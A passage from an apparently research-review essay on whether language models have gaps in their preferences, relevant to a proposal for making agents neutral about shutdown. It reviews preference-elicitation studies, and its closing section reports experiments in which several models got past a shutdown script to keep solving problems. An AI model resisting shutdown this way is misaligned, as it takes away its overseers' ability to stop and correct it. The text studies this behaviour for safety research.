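where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The fit improved with scale. Across models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities on pairs held back from the fitting had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Preference cycles became rarer, and fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in the largest models.

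Mazeika and colleagues used average confidence as a proxy for completeness. If a model picks the same outcome of a pair in 18 of 20 answers, its confidence on that pair is 90%. In the NeurIPS version of their paper, they reported an average of 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for a program that answers at random. (The program scores above 50% because 20 coin flips seldom split evenly.) Larger models were more confident, which the researchers interpreted as a form of emerging completeness.

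Confidence measures how decisive an agent is, not how complete its preferences are. An agent that was exactly indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and the lowest possible confidence, so becoming less indifferent doesn't make an agent's preferences more complete.

On Thornley's definition, a model that always picks the same outcome from a pair has no gap between those outcomes, so a more decisive model has fewer pairs where a gap could be. GPT-4o still had some. If it always picked the same outcome in some pairs and split evenly in the rest, an average of 90.3% would mean that it split evenly in nearly a quarter of them. The share among all possible pairs is probably lower, because the researchers' procedure concentrated on outcomes that looked close in value.

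A good fit doesn't rule out a gap either, because this utility model can predict the same choices a gap would produce. Suppose plain mint has a mean utility of 0 and mint with chips a mean of 1, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, while pistachio has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. The formula then predicts that mint with chips will beat plain mint essentially every time, and that pistachio will beat plain mint 52% of the time and mint with chips 48% of the time. The ice cream customer makes the same choices, but has preferences that fit no ordinary utility function.

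The imitation fails when there are several options on each side of the gap. If the customer also always picks pistachio with nuts over plain pistachio, the two kinds of pistachio can't both have such a wide spread. This makes the fit more informative about the large gaps that POST requires. If the 500 outcomes had fallen into two equal classes, and every choice between the classes had been a coin toss, about half of all pairs would have been unpredictable, and the fit's accuracy on a random sample of pairs could hardly have exceeded 75%. Its accuracy for GPT-4o was 92%, so GPT-4o probably had no gap of that size among these outcomes, though it could have had many small ones.

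Mazeika and colleagues also found that the value larger models placed on a lottery was closer to the average value of its outcomes. A neutral agent has to depart from this pattern when the lottery determines when it will be shut down, so developers shouldn't expect neutrality to appear without special training.

In another test, larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The researchers measured the size of a reversal by the difference between the two options' fitted utilities. That difference would usually be small for a pair with a gap, so the result gives no reason to think that a model would defend its gaps.

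### What happens when a model may decline to choose

*Utility Engineering* reported that GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently depending on nationality, one of the paper's best-known findings. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in pairs. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included that option.

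They also found that models' answers to survey questions changed when the options were listed in reverse order, often by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. In Mazeika and colleagues' own checks, GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes stayed much the same across seven languages, misspelled prompts, different phrasings and different labels for the options. But none of those checks let the model decline to choose, so GPT-4o may have a stable ranking only when it is forced to choose.

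In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) ran a wider test with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They asked which of two values matters more and allowed the models to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. The remaining answers predicted behaviour better than when the models had to pick a value. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the values it professed and its forced choices in concrete dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 once it could decline to rank the values. This suggests that forcing an answer adds considerable noise when the model only slightly prefers one value.

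These neutral answers should not count as gaps. "Equal Preference" describes a tie, and "Depends" may only be a request for more details. A model that has learned to sound even-handed about human lives may also say it has no preference, whatever it would do if forced to choose.

Models can also fill in gaps in other people's preferences. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models partial information about people's preferences and asked questions that the information didn't settle. When neither of two bundles of goods was better item by item, all four models almost always favoured the one containing the person's single favourite item, even if that was the only item in the bundle and the other bundle had 20. They rarely mentioned that this was an assumption.

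An assistant that reasons this way would act for its user as if the user's preferences were complete, but it wouldn't necessarily act on one consistent ranking. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items and for swapping one item for another, and found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers.

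### Telling a gap from a tie

Decisive answers don't show that an agent has no gaps in its preferences. An agent with gaps is still perfectly predictable if it keeps what it has unless offered something it prefers. A language model can look just as predictable if its users set it to always give its most likely answer, because it then gives an answer with a 51% probability every time. Random answers don't show that there is a gap either, for the same reasons as with the models trained with DReST, and because they could also come from careless reading.

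Mazeika and colleagues came close to a direct test. They asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000, and always chose the car when the amount was $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose.

The example shows that the model's choices depend on the amount of money. But someone with a modest preferential gap between $3,000 and a car would also take $10,000 over the car and the car over $1,000. To tell a gap from a tie, the researchers would have needed to test a much smaller change, such as an extra $100.

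Suppose they asked three questions, 100 times each, and counted how often the model chose the option listed second in each row:

| Choice | Exact tie | Gap | Tie with noisy choices | Answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car or $3,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Car or $3,100 | 100 | 50 | 60 | 50 |
| $3,000 or $3,100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 50 |

Without the last row, an agent that overlooks the extra $100 would look the same as one with a gap. If the model has a single ranking and is equally noisy about every option, an even split in the top row means that the other two rows must match, whereas they differ if the model has a gap.

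The car has to be a particular car in a known condition, because a model that is unsure what it would be getting could produce the same numbers as one with a gap in its preferences, until it found out. The researchers would also need to ask each question in a fresh conversation, report results for the two orders of the options separately, and sample answers instead of always taking the most likely one. A hundred answers per question are enough to tell 50% from 100%, but it takes roughly 1,600 to tell 50% from 55% with any reliability.

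They could then keep raising the sum to measure how wide the gap is. For shutdown, the options would be runs of different lengths, such as one that earns $50 by noon and one that earns $90 by midnight. An agent that satisfies POST would still choose between them at random if the midnight run earned $900, but it would always choose $900 at midnight over $90 at midnight.

The same test would help distinguish selection from self-repair. If ordinary training removes gaps, later checkpoints of a model should show fewer of them than earlier ones. If models repair themselves, gaps should shrink when a model has time to reason about its choices, even without further training.

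### Newer models and improved options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, improved options step by step, though they were looking for incoherence rather than gaps. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. As an outcome improves, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose it.

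On average, the models picked the better of two versions in 97.3% of direct comparisons. Their choices were much less orderly when they compared these versions with other outcomes. On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step series never went down, and the best result was 80.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning turned on.

These failures mostly don't look like gaps. The researchers report that the models' choices were usually decisive, so a model typically fails by picking an outcome over a rival and then picking the rival over an improved version of that outcome. The ice cream customer never does this reliably. The experiment could also have missed real gaps, because the researchers set the models to give their most likely answer, which leaves little room for random choice. And a model that chose at random, with equal odds, at every step would almost always have failed the test, because seven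 counts out of 20 seldom come out in rising order.

The results still fit poorly with the prediction that capable models drift towards a single utility function. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3%. Ministral 3B, which is far smaller and doesn't reason before answering, scored 58.2%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by between 17 and 33 percentage points, which is what small-scale self-repair would look like. But it lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%, and it raised GPT-5.4's score on questions about religion only from 7% to 10%.

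In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) report a pattern closer to gaps. They tested seven open-weight models for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if x beats y at least half the time, and y beats z at least half the time, then x beats z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The condition holds for any single ranking with the same kind of noise on every option. The ice cream customer violates it, because mint with chips always beats plain mint and plain mint draws with pistachio, but mint with chips only draws with pistachio.

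All seven models violated the condition too, on moral dilemmas, jokes and factual questions, even when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. A mixture of several rankings, with one drawn at random for each answer, often predicted the choices better than any single ranking. Such a mixture resembles the committee of utility functions that can describe an agent with gaps in its preferences, as the rankings by richness and by freshness describe the customer.

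The condition can also fail for reasons other than gaps. In one dilemma about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete. A gap doesn't explain this cycle. Confusion can also play a part. It took the equivalent of nearly five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers to factual questions about which American cities have more people. Those questions have correct answers, so the extra rankings must reflect confusion, and some of the extra rankings on the moral dilemmas may too.

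### Choices that don't affect effort

Wentworth judges an agent's preferences by what it will spend resources on. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran something like that test on seven models. They fitted utilities to each model's forced choices, and these utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. Sometimes the model had ranked that outcome high, and sometimes low.

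Other language models, acting as judges, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were urged to try hard, the judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better.

So a model's stated choices can form a nearly complete ranking that makes no detectable difference to how well it works. Forced choices could therefore be misleading evidence about the shutdown proposal, since a model that reliably picks the longer run in a questionnaire might do nothing to obtain it, while one that picks at random might still try to stay on during a real task. But the competition is a weak test of this, because a model may not believe in the sponsor, or may already be working about as hard as it does without a direct instruction.

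### Models that kept working after a shutdown warning

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) in which thirteen models solved a list of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. Grok 4 and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 got past the script and answered more problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

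Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else. In a follow-up, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models that complying meant continuing to run the command. None of the three then resisted, even when told that a more capable system would replace them.

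Thorstad takes this as a reason not to read too much into the original result, and that seems fair. The models were told to finish the problems but were not clearly told that the shutdown mattered more.

Neither experiment reveals much about gaps. A model that carries on in 95% of runs under one instruction and stops in every run under another chooses fairly reliably both times, so it looks like an agent whose preference depends on its instructions. An agent that satisfied POST would have no preference between stopping and carrying on under either instruction, if it was certain how long each run would last. Grok 4's 72% is the only figure here that might suggest a lack of preference, but it could equally come from a model that was unsure which instruction took priority. To find out, researchers would have to vary the value of the remaining problems and see whether the rate changed.
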